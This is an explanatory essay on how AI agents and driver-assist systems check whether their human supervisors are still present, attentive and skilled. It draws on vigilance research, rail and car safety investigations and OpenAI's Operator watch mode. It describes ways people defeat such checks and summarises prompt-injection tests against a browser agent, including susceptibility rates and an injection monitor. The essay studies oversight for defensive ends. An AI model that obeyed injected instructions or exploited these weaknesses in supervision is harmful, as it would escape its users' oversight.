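# AI Agents That Check Whether Their User Can Still Supervise Them

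## What an agent can check, and why users stop supervising well

An AI agent carries out a task in many steps, using tools such as a web browser or command line. Developers often keep a human in the loop, a person who approves, watches or can stop what the agent does. They usually do this with approval prompts, in which the agent asks permission to take one action, such as running a command or sending a message. Prompts protect against mistakes only if the person pays attention, understands what the prompt shows and has the skill to judge it. Some systems test these conditions during use by pausing when the user looks away, planting errors to see whether the user catches them, or quizzing the user before letting work through. No deployed agent appears to combine these tests, so the evidence comes from systems that use one of them and from older practice in transport and security.

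Suppose a developer asks a coding agent to move an online shop to a new database. The agent works for three hours and shows sixty approval prompts, about one every three minutes. She carefully reads the first dozen, which are for harmless actions such as listing the files in a folder, installing a library and running the tests. By the second hour she is answering email in another window and clicking "approve" whenever a prompt appears. She approves prompt 47 as quickly as the rest, although it is for a command that deletes the old customer table before anyone has checked the copy.

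### Four things a check can test

A presence check tests whether the user is there and responsive. The developer passes at prompt 47 because she clicked within two seconds. An attention check tests whether the user is looking at and processing what the agent does. She fails this one, since a webcam would show that her eyes were on her email. Hemmerich, Luna and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding vigilance and its decrement*, similarly distinguish alertness (a general readiness to react) from vigilance (the directed monitoring for rare but critical events), and a click is evidence only of some alertness.

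Now suppose she closes her email, reads the command and sees that it deletes a table. Because the agent started the copying job in the background at prompt 31, she does not know that it still has an hour to run. A comprehension check tests whether the user understands a particular piece of the agent's work. Here, the agent could expose the gap by asking her where the customers' addresses will be after this command.

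A skill examination is a periodic test of whether a person can still do or judge the work, often without the machine's help. The developer might correctly answer the question about the addresses because the answer is in the agent's summary, yet be unable to plan a migration herself after two years of leaving that to agents. She would then be unlikely to notice a step missing from the summary. A skilled person can still fail the other checks, as when an engineer with twenty years of database work passes an examination but fails a presence check later that day.

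Every check needs a signal, a threshold, a schedule and a fallback. The signal is what the system measures, and the threshold is the value at which it counts the user as having failed. The schedule sets when the check runs. The fallback is what the system does after a failure, such as pausing, handing over to someone else or restricting the agent.

In the developer's session, the signal might be the time between a prompt appearing and her click, with a threshold of two seconds. The schedule might cover only commands that delete data, and the fallback might hold the command until she types the name of the table. Two seconds is more than enough to review a command she has already seen twenty times, so the check will sometimes stop her when she is supervising well. A longer threshold would stop her more often and teach her to wait before clicking. A separate question after every prompt would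 double what she has to answer, from sixty things to 120. A fallback that only recorded her failure would not prevent the deletion.

### What Mackworth's clock measured

Research on why people stop noticing things began with radar during the Second World War. The National Academies' *Vigilance and Target Detection* recounts that British airborne observers hunting German submarines over the Bay of Biscay missed more and more radar blips as a watch went on, even though they had extensive training and every reason to try. In 1943 the psychologist Norman Mackworth was commissioned to find out why.

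Mackworth built a laboratory version of the job, which Shalev describes in *Mackworth's clock is still ticking*. A six-inch pointer moved around a plain white surface, one step each second, and occasionally skipped a step. Subjects had to report the skips. There were twelve in 20 minutes, so about one step in a hundred was a skip. Some people watched for an hour, some for two hours, and some for two half-hours with a half-hour break.

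In Mackworth's two-hour watch, accuracy fell by about 10 percent after 30 minutes and then declined more slowly, according to the National Academies. A break after the first half-hour fully restored performance. Mackworth also tried two additions to the watch. Waiting for telephone instructions hurt subjects' performance overall, but their detections rose sharply when a single message after an hour encouraged them to try harder. The other addition, which had no effect, was a second display that showed an aircraft entering a danger zone, where Mackworth had told subjects to be on high alert and expect more signals.

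*The vigilance decrement* (2025), a review of the 75 years of research since, concludes that interruptions, breaks and feedback on performance can reduce or remove the decline, while urging people to pay attention does not. The telephone message both interrupted people and urged them on, so that condition cannot show which of the two helped. The danger-zone result makes the interruption the more likely cause. If so, a banner telling the developer to review each command carefully would help her little, but a forced pause might help more.

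The decline is less dramatic than later writers have made it sound. Teichner (1972), in *Predicting Human Performance III*, pooled 37 vigilance studies and found that for stationary signals the loss was small and essentially complete in about 35 minutes. He attributed the larger losses with moving signals partly to tired eyes. He also sharply criticized experimenters for giving subjects little practice and seldom establishing how well they could detect the signal before the watch began. The starting level deserves as much attention as the fall. Of three typical curves that *The vigilance decrement* reproduces, one drops from near 85 percent of signals detected to about 75, and the other two drop from roughly 70 percent to slightly above 50, so these watchers missed many signals even while fresh.

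Psychologists disagree about why watchers start to miss signals. A watcher may lose sensitivity, becoming worse at telling a signal from a non-signal. She may adopt a stricter criterion, so that she can tell them apart as well as before but demands more evidence before she reports anything. Or she may have stopped looking. Each explanation already had support in papers published in 1963, and Hemmerich and colleagues report that more recent studies favour the stricter criterion and lapses of attention over lost sensitivity. The cause matters for the design of checks because a camera can detect a user who has looked away, but not one who looks at every prompt and has become reluctant to object. To detect that reluctance, the designer needs a planted item, which is a known error or threat inserted to see whether the reviewer catches it.

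It is uncertain how far any of this applies to agents. Cabrall, Happee and de Winter (2016), in *From Mackworth's clock to the open road*, compared the classic experiments with 69 tasks from research on driver vigilance, using 18 features such as rare signals, a solitary observer and a prolonged watch. The tasks that formed part of normal driving shared on average only 36 percent of the features, and another 46 percent could not be determined from the publications. Unlike a signal on Mackworth's clock, an approval prompt alerts the user when it appears. Prompts are also less frequent than laboratory events. The developer sees one every three minutes, while laboratory events come at rates like five or thirty a minute, and performance declines more steeply at the faster rates. The clock is a better model for someone watching an agent click through web pages.

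Complexity also makes the evidence harder to interpret. The National Academies chapter describes experiments in which people monitored between 6 and 36 sources for several hours with little or no decline in performance, though they missed signals throughout.

People can also pass a vigilance test without being vigilant. In 1952 the psychologist Brian Shackel took the clock test on consecutive nights without sleep, and his scores did not get worse. According to Gizmodo's *How One Man Beat The Mackworth Clock*, he paced the room counting clicks and pressed the button whenever the pointer was one space ahead of his count. Because the test had a 15-second grace period, these presses usually counted as correct detections. Nobody asked him about his method at the time. A developer could similarly fool an agent that measures approval time by learning to wait three seconds before approving.

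### Trusting the machine and losing the practice

Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's output even when it is wrong. The developer could fall into it without boredom or a long shift, even at the first prompt, while she is still reading. When the agent proposes a command and gives a fluent reason for it, she starts her own judgement from that proposal. Research by Dhanorkar and colleagues found that experienced developers who supervise coding agents take shortcuts of this sort. They treat the agent's plan as a reliable guide to what it will do, and they assume that code is correct if it passes its automated tests. A rest break restored Mackworth's watchers, but it gives such a developer no new reason to doubt the plan.

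The third source of decline is the loss of unused skills over months and years. Bainbridge (1983), in *Ironies of Automation*, wrote about chemical plants and similar industrial processes, where a computer does the routine control and a human operator takes over when something goes wrong. Physical skills deteriorate without use, so a formerly experienced operator who has spent his time monitoring may now be an inexperienced one. Mental skills also deteriorate, because people retrieve knowledge well only if they use it often, and they build it up only by acting and seeing the results. Yet operators usually have to take over when the process is behaving abnormally, which takes more skill than average. Bainbridge suspected that the automated plants of her day were relying on the skills of former manual operators, and that the next generation would not have those skills.

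The operator also lacks context. She observed that manual operators came into the control room 15 to 30 minutes before taking over, to get a feel for what the process was doing. Someone who must step in suddenly has no time to do this. The developer at prompt 47 has the same problem even if she starts paying full attention, because the command makes sense only in light of the forty-six earlier ones.

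Her criticism of monitoring is harsher. Engineers installed the computer because it does the job better than the operator, yet they ask the operator to check it. If the computer weighs more factors than a person can, and does so faster, the operator cannot verify its decisions as they happen and can only judge whether they look acceptable. She called this an "impossible task". She also doubted two obvious remedies. Plants made operators keep a log to hold their attention, but people can write down numbers without noticing what they are. Artificially raising the rate of computer failures would give operators more to detect, but it would also make them distrust the system. Vigilance research still gives some reason to try planted errors. People detect a larger share of signals when signals are frequent, and several studies found that people who train with frequent signals do better afterwards,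 even when the signals become rare. Revealing a planted error as a test straight after the user's decision might keep this benefit with less damage to trust, but neither her work nor the vigilance research establishes this.

Bainbridge reasoned mostly from cases and other people's studies, and she overstated the decline in vigilance. She cited Mackworth for the claim that even a highly motivated person cannot maintain effective visual attention for more than about half an hour when very little happens. Mackworth's subjects got worse by about a tenth in that time but kept catching signals. Bainbridge's argument about practice does not depend on the half-hour limit. It leads to her last irony, that the most successful automated systems, which rarely need a human operator, may need the greatest investment in training one. She proposed a short period of hands-on control in every shift or, if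 that wasn't possible, practice on a simulator.

### The claim that oversight degrades the overseer

Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026) apply this reasoning to AI agents in their position paper, *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*. They argue that because an agent chooses its own sequence of steps, nobody can list every failure before release, so someone has to judge its actions while it runs. This is usually the user, who is also trying to get a job done. Plans, reasoning traces and tool calls reach her faster than she can review them. She also develops approval fatigue, scrutinizing approval prompts less as she answers more of them. Meanwhile, the agent does the work that used to maintain her skills. She steps in less, loses track of what the agent is doing, and so becomes less able to step in. Mitchell et al. write that "oversight degrades the overseer", and add that developers may train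 later agents on her careless approvals.

The support for these steps is uneven. Experiments establish that vigilance declines, but the people in them were watching clocks and lights. For damage to thinking, Mitchell and colleagues cite a study that found weaker brain connectivity in people who wrote essays with a language model, which they call initial evidence. It is indirect, because those people weren't supervising an agent and brain connectivity doesn't measure how many errors someone catches. For approval fatigue and the tedium of reviewing an agent's code, Mitchell and colleagues rely largely on self-reports and early research on coding agents. The step from control rooms to agents is an analogy. It fits well where the user's job has become watching, but less well where the user can stop the agent without harm, since nobody can stop an aircraft in flight. The training loop is their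 own hypothesis, which they label "potential".

Mitchell and colleagues' slogan also treats using AI and overseeing it as the same thing, and most of their evidence concerns use. They can answer that an agent's user is also its overseer, which is generally true of an individual developer but less so of a specialist reviewer in a company. A direct test would have people supervise agents for months, then compare their catch rate (the share of real or planted errors that a reviewer stops) with that of a control group. Mitchell and colleagues describe no such experiment. *Keeping an Eye on AI* (2026), a framework for human oversight, does offer support for the loss of skill, citing studies of eroding expertise in safety-critical work.

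Mitchell and colleagues sort their remedies into six groups. Only some of them test the user.

| Group | Examples | Use as a check |
|---|---|---|
| Strategic friction | The user records her own decision before seeing the agent's; a prompt asks what assumption her approval rests on | The question can serve as a comprehension check |
| Decision design | Limits on what the agent may do alone; review of related actions in one batch; automatic pre-checks | None; these reduce the number of prompts |
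| Behavioral monitoring | Tracking of review time, disagreements and requests for information; planted errors; audits of past decisions | Mostly attention checks |
| Trainings and exercises | Regular work without AI; practice in spotting likely errors and one's own fatigue | A skill examination, if someone scores the exercise |
| Workload and scheduling | Breaks, rotation between tasks, shifts | Possible fallbacks after a failed check |
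| Role design | Expert reviewers; reviewers who do not profit from approval; no targets for volume | None; a skill examination could help to select reviewers |

They want organisations to combine these, but they acknowledge that monitoring has drawbacks. It is workplace surveillance, and an employer can use the data for performance reviews. It is also subject to Goodhart's law, which says that a measure stops being a good one once people aim for it, as in Shackel's trick. Two of the monitoring ideas are new proposals. One tracks whether a user asks for more information when the stakes rise, and the other tracks whether the agent's style changes as the user tires. The idea of planting errors comes from earlier work, and they suggest that missing one could trigger a break, a rotation or retraining.

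One of the three objections Mitchell and colleagues answer is that people will adapt to agents, as they learned how far to trust search engines. They reply that a search engine returns a page for the user to evaluate, while an agent takes actions that the user must authorise in the middle of a plan, and that agents are changing faster than people can adjust. The difference is real, but it does not show that adaptation will fail. Teichner knew of at least two studies in which practice considerably reduced missed signals, though he suspected that motivation fell over repeated sessions. Nobody in this exchange has followed users of agents for long enough to know whether they will adapt.

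They half agree with the suggestion that better explanations and logs will suffice. But they argue that an explanation helps only a user who still has the attention and skill to examine it, and that a persuasive wrong one can anchor her judgement. No display cures the fatigue of a long session or supplies expertise the user lacks. This is their most convincing reply because it doesn't depend on a claim about permanent harm.

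The remaining objection is that well-aligned agents, which reliably do what people intend, will make oversight unnecessary. Proponents of oversight reply that nobody has demonstrated this, that current rules require oversight anyway, and that training on users' preferences cannot produce such agents on its own, because users prefer fluent and agreeable output even when it makes them less vigilant. These are reasonable grounds for supervising the agents people use now, but they give little indication of how long supervision will be needed.

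A less discussed problem is that the user may be unable to supervise the agent even when rested, attentive and expert. *Keeping an Eye on AI* accepts that real-time oversight may be infeasible for some systems, much as Bainbridge did for computers that decide faster than an operator can follow. A user of such a system could pass every presence, attention and skill check and still approve the wrong command. The designer would then have to slow the agent down or take the decision away from both the user and the agent.

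## Attention alarms in trains and partly automated cars

Railways were checking on their drivers long before AI agents existed. The simplest device is the dead man's control, a pedal or handle that the driver must hold down to keep the brakes from applying. It is only a crude check that the driver is present. *Insufficient brake application contributes to buffer stop collision*, a report by the Australian Transport Safety Bureau (ATSB), describes an accident in Melbourne. The driver reported losing consciousness on the way into a siding, and the train ran into the buffer stop. ATSB reported that later tests found no fault in the train's handle that would have contributed. The handle needed a downward pressure of only 0.6 to 1 kg, which a limp arm can exert, and this may be why it did not stop the train in time.

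A vigilance alarm, which replaced the dead man's control on some trains and supplemented it on others, requires the driver to do something every so often. ATSB's *Low-speed collision between trains M05519A and M05519B* (2024) describes the cycle on the mining company BHP's iron-ore locomotives in Western Australia. A timer restarts whenever the driver moves the throttle or brake, sounds the horn or presses a reset button. After 70 seconds without any of these, lights flash in the cab. A tone starts at 75 seconds and reaches full volume at 85. At 90 seconds the emergency brakes come on.

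Before dawn on 2 March 2024, two of these trains, each about 1.4 km long, were waiting to unload at Port Hedland. The driver of the rear train had more than 30 years' experience and was on a fourth consecutive night shift. When the train in front moved up, the driver opened the throttle to follow it. Over the next few minutes the alarm sounded four times, and each time the driver pressed reset three to five seconds after the tone began. The trains were 47 metres apart at the last press. Fourteen seconds later, the rear train hit the stationary one at 12 km/h. Nobody was hurt. The driver remembered opening the throttle and then waking up on impact, but did not remember any alarm.

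The alarm had worked as its designers intended. The tone always requires the same response, so with enough repetition a driver can give it without thinking, or even half asleep. The ATSB had already described this reflex after a 2019 collision between two freight trains. It concluded that vigilance systems catch a driver who is absent or completely incapacitated, but are much less effective with one who is tired or distracted. Asking the driver would not have helped either. The Port Hedland driver had slept badly for days and rated that sleep 1 out of 10, yet reported feeling well rested before the shift and did not consider filling in a fatigue assessment.

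BHP proposed varying the interval between alerts and making the driver use different controls for consecutive resets. Random intervals would work against a driver who presses the button in anticipation, as Shackel did with Mackworth's clock. This driver waited for the tone every time, so the change of controls would probably have helped more. ATSB does not report a trial of either change. BHP also added face-to-face fatigue assessments and another check-in during each shift.

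The locomotive's data log shows that about an hour before the collision, the driver reset the timer at 74 seconds, in response to the lights alone. All eight later resets came only after the tone had been sounding for three to six seconds. The alarm did not distinguish between the early press and the late ones. One early press is weak evidence, but the delay before a response could be a more useful signal than the response itself.

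### Measuring hands and eyes

A partly automated car steers within its lane and keeps its distance from the car in front, while the driver watches the road and takes over when the system fails. Tesla's Autopilot, Ford's BlueCruise and General Motors' Super Cruise all work this way. The driver has to do, at motorway speed, the kind of monitoring that Bainbridge thought people did badly. Manufacturers check whether she is paying attention by tracking her hands, her eyes or both.

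Many cars detect hands by measuring torque, the twisting force on the steering wheel. If the software registers a small turning force, it treats this as a sign that someone is holding the wheel and restarts a timer. Warnings begin if the timer runs out. But a hand can rest on the wheel without turning it. *Finding windows of opportunity* (Mueller, Gershon and colleagues, 2024), a field study of Autopilot, found that drivers already had at least one hand on the wheel before 52 percent of the mildest warnings. Torque can also come from something other than a hand, such as a knee, and drivers stopped 126 of the study's 3,858 warnings by nudging the wheel this way. Some manufacturers instead use touch sensors in the wheel, which can register a still hand but can't detect whether the driver is reading a phone held in the other one.

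Gaze monitoring uses a camera pointed at the driver's face. Software finds the head and, in better systems, the eyes, estimates where they point, and compares that direction with the area where the road should be. A timer runs while the driver looks elsewhere. This catches a driver reading a phone if the camera has a clear view. Popa (2026), in *Lawmaker demands federal action after 43 Tesla drivers were filmed asleep*, describes Tesla owners who defeat the camera with sunglasses, dolls' heads and photographs of themselves. Even a better camera will not reveal that a driver facing the road is thinking about something else. Mueller and colleagues point out that no technology on the market can detect what a driver is thinking.

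A software agent can usually pause when its user fails a check, but a car that stops suddenly on a motorway creates a new danger. Manufacturers therefore design their cars to give mild warnings first and to slow down only after the driver has ignored several. The steering usually stays on to keep the car in its lane. Many manufacturers also lock the driver out of the automation afterwards. The slowdown protects a driver who has fallen ill, while the lockout is mainly for one who ignores the warnings on purpose. The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a US non-profit that tests cars, set times for these steps in *First partial driving automation safeguard ratings show industry has work to do* (2024).

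| Stage | BHP locomotive (time since last control input) | Autopilot in a 2020 Model 3 | IIHS requirement (time since driver disengaged) |
|---|---|---|---|
| First warning | Flashing lights at 70 seconds, tone at 75 | Grey icon of hands on a wheel, written instruction and flashing blue light, without sound, for up to about 15 seconds | Two kinds of alert, such as light and sound, within 10 seconds |
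| Stronger warning | Tone at full volume at 85 seconds | Red icon with one tone, then two tones | A third kind of alert, or slowing, before 20 seconds |
| Action | Emergency brakes at 90 seconds | Continuous tone, slowing, and no Autopilot for the rest of the trip | Slowing within 35 seconds, a call for help, and no automation for the rest of the drive |

Mueller and colleagues recorded three cases in which Autopilot went straight from the silent icon to slowing and lockout, skipping the stages in between.

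### The Autopilot investigations and the recall

The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the US car safety regulator, spent more than two years investigating whether Tesla's Autopilot kept drivers engaged. NHTSA's *Additional Information Regarding EA22002* (2024) covers 956 crashes in which Autopilot was allegedly in use. NHTSA excluded several hundred because another vehicle was at fault, Autopilot was not fully on, or the evidence was inconclusive. In 211 of the remaining crashes, which killed 14 people, the front of the Tesla struck something in its path.

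For 109 of the frontal crashes, investigators could work out how long the hazard would have been visible to an attentive driver. It was visible for at least five seconds in 59 of these crashes, and for ten seconds or more in 19 of those 59. In 82 percent of the 135 incidents with data on the driver's reaction, the driver had satisfied Tesla's own test of engagement but either did not brake or braked less than a second before impact.

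NHTSA's evidence shows that a driver could satisfy a torque sensor while failing to react to something in plain view. The agency called Autopilot's safeguards a "weak driver engagement system" for a car that let the automation do so much. It also criticised Autopilot for resisting drivers who tried to adjust the steering and then switching off, which could discourage them from taking part in the driving. Because NHTSA looked only at crashes, its evidence cannot establish how often inattentive drivers satisfy the sensor. It also cannot give a crash rate, because Tesla mostly learned of crashes in which an airbag or similar device fired, and only 18 percent of crashes reported to US police involve an airbag.

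Tesla filed a recall in December 2023 and fixed the affected cars with a software update. The update had reached 2,002,587 of the 2,031,220 cars by July 2025, according to NHTSA's *Recall Quarterly Report 23V838* (2025). According to NHTSA's *Information Request ID RQ24009* (2024), it made monitoring stricter just after the driver switched Autopilot on and near traffic lights and similar controls away from highways. It enlarged the warnings on two models and moved them higher on the screen. It also let drivers choose to switch Autopilot on with a single pull of the stalk. The aim was that a driver who accidentally overrode the steering would also cancel the speed control and notice the car slowing.

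The biggest change was a longer lockout. Drivers had previously lost Autopilot for the rest of a trip, but now they would lose it for a week after three or five forced disengagements, depending on whether a cabin camera was available.

Within five months NHTSA had opened a new inquiry into whether the recall update was enough. It had counted 20 crashes in cars with the update, nine of them frontal, but that count means little without the distance those cars had driven. A test at NHTSA's research centre was more informative. With the cabin camera obscured, testers found no difference between the old and new software in when the warnings began. This matters because the recall was meant for the sort of driver who would cover the lens. The single-pull option was also off by default in cars already on the road, and the testers found that a driver could change the setting while moving.

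### Safeguard ratings and two fatal BlueCruise crashes

IIHS engineers tried to trick the systems by covering the camera lens, obscuring the driver's face, looking down and taking their hands off the wheel. In cars that permit hands-free driving, they also held a foam block the size of a phone. Of the 14 systems they tested in 2024, none earned the top rating of good. Lexus Teammate was rated acceptable, two systems were marginal and 11 were poor. Both Tesla systems were rated poor, although IIHS tested software from before the recall.

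The systems were worse at detecting inattention than at warning drivers. In the IIHS results, four systems have a good score for attention reminders, but none has one for driver monitoring. BMW's system did not react to a covered lens. General Motors' Super Cruise warned promptly and was the only system to meet every emergency requirement, but it scored poor on monitoring. Prompt warnings are of little use if the car doesn't detect that the driver has stopped watching. Seven systems also warned too slowly, with no combined light and sound in the first 15 seconds.

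Ford had the best scores across these two categories, acceptable for monitoring and good for reminders, although both its systems earned a poor rating overall. In the Mustang Mach-E, the systems responded at once when engineers covered the lens or the driver's face, and missed only the foam block. In early 2024, two 2022 Mach-Es using BlueCruise hit stationary vehicles at highway speed in San Antonio and Philadelphia, killing three people. The National Transportation Safety Board, the federal accident investigator, found that neither driver had tried to brake. NTSB (2026) concluded that overreliance on the automation contributed to both crashes. Shepardson reported that the agency also found that Ford's monitoring does not deal effectively with distraction. According to CBT News, an updated version of BlueCruise would not have prevented the crashes.

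Alcohol complicates the Philadelphia case, because NTSB named the driver's impairment in its probable cause and a drunk driver may look at the road and still be unable to react. Even so, the two crashes show a gap in the IIHS scores for monitoring and reminders. IIHS measures whether a car detects certain behaviour and how quickly it responds, but not whether the driver then sees a stopped car in time.

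### What drivers learned from the reminders

The best evidence on how people adapt comes from the Autopilot study by Mueller and colleagues at IIHS and the Massachusetts Institute of Technology. They lent 14 people, 12 of them men, a 2020 Tesla Model 3 for a month each. None had used partial automation before, and each received half an hour of instruction in the parked car and an hour of training on the road. At the time, Autopilot monitored drivers only through the steering wheel. The participants drove 12,161 miles with Autopilot on, while the researchers' cameras recorded their hands, eyes and other activities.

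About 98 percent of the 3,858 warnings ended at the silent icon. Between the first and fourth weeks, these mild warnings rose 26 percent, from 262 to 331 per 1,000 miles, while escalated warnings fell 64 percent, from 4.2 to 1.5. Sixteen warnings ended in a lockout, nine of them in the first week and one in the last.

IIHS emphasized two different points when it presented the results. In IIHS's *Drivers quickly learn to skirt limits set by partial automation systems* (2024), Mueller calls escalating reminders "very effective in getting drivers to change their behavior", but adds that better safeguards are needed to turn this into attentive driving. David Harkey, the institute's president, says that people who learn that nudging the wheel counts as attention will nudge the wheel.

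Either account could explain the drop in escalations and lockouts. A driver who was paying more attention would let fewer warnings escalate, but so would one who had learned how long she could ignore them. The mild warnings are a better test, because greater attention should have made them rarer, but they became more common. In the periods around these warnings, the share of time with both hands off the wheel was 33 percentage points higher in the fourth week than in the first, so the torque sensor's false alarms do not explain the rise. The share of time spent on things unrelated to driving rose by nine points. Drivers still took about 2.8 seconds to put a hand back on the wheel, but they took their hands off again about a second sooner after the warning stopped.

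The glance data are less worrying. Around the mild warnings, glances away from both the road and the car's display rose by nine points, but glances at the display fell by eight, so time spent looking at the road can't have fallen much. Drivers may have stopped reading a message they already knew. But nothing here suggests that they watched the road more, so Harkey's account fits the data better.

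These findings have several limitations. The researchers examined only the warnings and the ten seconds before and after each one, so they cannot say what drivers did for the rest of each trip. Glance data were missing for about a third of the mild warnings, often because of darkness or sunglasses. One driver accounted for 12 of the 16 lockouts. All the drivers were getting used to an unfamiliar car as well as to Autopilot. Most importantly, nobody drove without the reminders for comparison, and attention might have slipped even further without them.

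*Behavior change associated with using partial automation among three samples of drivers*, a companion study of Volvo's Pilot Assist, gives some reason to think that drivers' attention slips despite reminders. It followed 29 drivers in groups of ten, ten and nine, which used successive versions of the software for four weeks each. According to IIHS, all three groups ate, groomed themselves and handled devices more with Pilot Assist than without it. The first two groups became more distracted in the second half of the month. Only the third group had Volvo's updated attention reminders. Its drivers did not become more distracted over the month, but they were distracted more than 30 percent of the time from the start. Ian Reagan, who led the study, could not say whether the software caused the differences between groups.

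Reminders may still prevent crashes even if they don't make drivers more attentive. Longer lapses carry a higher risk of a crash, and drivers using Autopilot moved from a few long lapses towards many short ones. But IIHS warns that short lapses can become so frequent that the attention between them is of little use. The study does not show how frequent they must be for that to happen.

The reminders also drew drivers' eyes away from the road for about three seconds, because the icon appeared on a screen in the middle of the dashboard. Drivers looked at the road 77 percent of the time just before a mild warning and 56 percent of the time during it. The recall's larger, higher message may reduce this distraction. A warning in the driver's line of sight, or a sound, would reduce it further.

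Lockouts at least affected the drivers who most needed them. Only four of the 14 drivers were ever locked out. Three of the four tried to switch Autopilot back on within about five minutes, two of them after only two seconds. They had either missed the message or not understood it. Slowing the car would not have been enough for these drivers, because only the lockout kept the automation off.

### Rules and loosening in 2026

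Europe requires approval before a system of this kind goes on sale. UN Regulation 171 sets the conditions for systems that steer and control speed under a driver's supervision, including that they monitor whether the driver is engaged. In April 2026 the Dutch vehicle authority approved Full Self-Driving (Supervised) under this regulation. This is Tesla's more capable system, which also changes lanes and obeys traffic signals. According to Popa, the process lasted 18 months and involved 1.6 million kilometres of driving in Europe and more than 400 requirements. Lithuania, Estonia, Denmark, Belgium and Slovenia then accepted the Dutch certificate without running their own tests. Outsiders cannot judge how well the monitoring performed because the assessment is confidential at Tesla's request.

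Dutch drivers must pass a tutorial and a quiz before they can switch the system on. The quiz tests their knowledge only at the start. After that, the car monitors their behaviour through the camera and steering wheel. Euro NCAP, which publishes safety ratings for new cars in Europe, also gives credit for driver monitoring, but manufacturers can still sell cars with low ratings.

The United States has no comparable approval step. Manufacturers certify their own cars, and NHTSA investigates when it suspects a defect. After the BlueCruise crashes, the NTSB called for standard performance requirements for partial automation, but it can only recommend them. NHTSA has widened its scrutiny of Tesla's Full Self-Driving. Claims Journal's *House Democrat Urges US Action Over Sleeping Tesla Drivers* (2026) describes an investigation of 2.9 million cars over traffic violations and crashes, and another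 of 3.2 million over the system's performance in poor visibility.

Tesla has been moving toward fewer attention warnings. In August 2025 it said that a coming update would "reduce the need for driver attention", and that later ones would nag drivers less. That December, a user asked Elon Musk, the company's chief executive, whether the latest version allowed texting at the wheel. He replied, "Depending on context of surrounding traffic, yes" (Fortune, 2025). Nearly every US state bans texting while driving, according to InsideEVs' *Tesla Full Self-Driving, Now With More Texting And Driving*. The driver is still responsible under Tesla's manual and cannot supervise while typing, though fewer warnings could be reasonable if the automation has become much safer.

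By September 2026 NBC News had found 43 videos of Tesla drivers who appeared to be asleep or otherwise disengaged in moving cars, 17 of them from that year. One owner who sleeps at the wheel told NBC that the taboo had faded as the system improved. The videos show that some drivers can sleep without the monitoring stopping them in time, but not how common this is, because people choose which videos to post.

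Raja Krishnamoorthi, a member of Congress from Illinois, asked the government what it would do about these drivers. He also objected to the message the car displays when it detects drowsiness, which encourages the driver to "stay focused with FSD". Topka, who heads NHTSA's defects office, had raised the same concern in 2025, when she asked Tesla how it reconciled the feature with a manual that requires constant attention. In most of the systems described here, a driver who fails the attention check eventually loses the automation. Tesla's car instead offers the automation to a driver it has just flagged as too drowsy to drive well, who would then have to supervise it.

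## Watch mode in OpenAI's browser agents

The user of a browser agent has to supervise it, much as a driver supervises a partly automated car. In January 2025 OpenAI released a browser agent called Operator to Pro subscribers in the United States. It looked at screenshots of web pages and clicked, scrolled and typed as a person would. OpenAI's *Operator System Card* (2025), which covers the product's risks and safeguards, describes a presence check called watch mode. On certain websites, Operator paused when the user became inactive or left the page, and the user could resume the task after coming back. OpenAI gave the example of email, where an agent might inadvertently share sensitive information.

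### One email task

Suppose a user asks Operator to delete all her notification emails from GitHub. Operator opens Gmail, where watch mode applies because the site handles sensitive data. She watches the agent search for the right label, but when she switches to another tab to read the news, Operator pauses.

When she returns, Operator asks her to monitor mail.google.com if she wants the task to resume. The message, which OpenAI reproduces in the card, also suggests enlarging the view of Operator's browser. She chooses "Monitor task" rather than "Keep paused", and Operator selects the emails. Then it stops again to ask whether it should delete them. Operator is supposed to request this confirmation even if she never looked away.

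Watch mode checks whether the user has the page open and is active, and pauses the agent if not. OpenAI does not specify how long the user can be inactive before the pause, so it could be ten seconds without a mouse movement or five minutes. The length matters because someone who is watching carefully has little reason to touch the mouse, and a short limit would keep interrupting the best supervisors.

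### What OpenAI measured

OpenAI first ran the model without safeguards on 100 prompts resembling the requests it expected from users, such as purchases and email management. The model made 13 errors, eight of which a user could have reversed within a few minutes. The other five were harder to reverse or possibly severe: an email to the wrong person, a wrong item in a food order, a medication reminder with the wrong date, and two cases in which the model removed labels from emails in bulk.

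OpenAI's main remedy was to have Operator ask the user for confirmation before it finalizes an action with effects in the world, such as sending an email or completing a purchase. In a test of 607 tasks across 20 categories of risky action, Operator asked in 92 percent of the cases that required a confirmation. OpenAI estimates that these confirmations reduce the risk from the model's mistakes by about 90 percent.

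OpenAI does not explain how it arrived at 90 percent, and the figure seems to assume a very careful user with almost no approval fatigue. If Operator asks for confirmation in 92 percent of cases, the user has to catch about 98 percent of the errors it shows her to prevent 90 percent of all errors. If she caught half, confirmations would prevent 46 percent. This check is rough because the two figures may come from different tasks and some errors do more damage than others.

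Refusals require less of the user's attention, because she has to do the task herself or give it up. In a synthetic test set, Operator refused 94 percent of high-risk requests, such as banking transactions. It refused 97 percent of a separate set of harmful requests, such as buying illegal goods.

| Safeguard | When it applies | What it asks of the user | OpenAI's figures |
|---|---|---|---|
| Confirmation | Just before an action such as a purchase or an email | Read and answer one question | Requested in 92 percent of required cases; risk from mistakes cut by about 90 percent |
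| Refusal of high-risk tasks | When the user requests something like a bank transfer | Do the task without the agent | 94 percent refused |
| Watch mode | Throughout the agent's work on a sensitive site | Stay on the page and remain active | None |

The card contains no figure for watch mode. The closest results are from OpenAI's tests of prompt injection, an attack in which a web page or email contains instructions that the agent mistakes for its user's. OpenAI collected 31 scenarios that had worked on older versions of the model. The final model was susceptible in 23 percent of them, compared with 62 percent without safeguards. After a manual review, OpenAI considered only one remaining example truly concerning. An automatic monitor caught it, and OpenAI adds that watch mode "also covered" it, which can only mean that the user would have had to be on the page. OpenAI does not report testing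 whether a user on the page would have noticed anything wrong.

OpenAI reported separate figures for the monitor but not for watch mode. The monitor scans Operator's screen and pauses the task if it finds a suspected injection. It caught 76 of 77 attacks and wrongly flagged 46 of 13,704 harmless screens. OpenAI could have measured watch mode similarly by having people supervise tasks with and without the forced pause and counting the errors they stopped.

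### ChatGPT agent, Atlas and Willison's objection

In July 2025 OpenAI merged Operator into ChatGPT agent, which could also run code and read the user's connected apps. OpenAI kept watch mode, which *Introducing ChatGPT agent* (2025) said applied to "certain critical tasks, like sending emails". OpenAI's help page, *ChatGPT agent*, instead said it applied to certain sites, so users could not easily tell when they had to watch. Other features encouraged users to leave the agent unattended, since it could notify their phone when it finished and repeat a task every week without a new request. OpenAI said at the launch that it would keep adjusting how much oversight it required, to make the agent more useful while keeping it safe.

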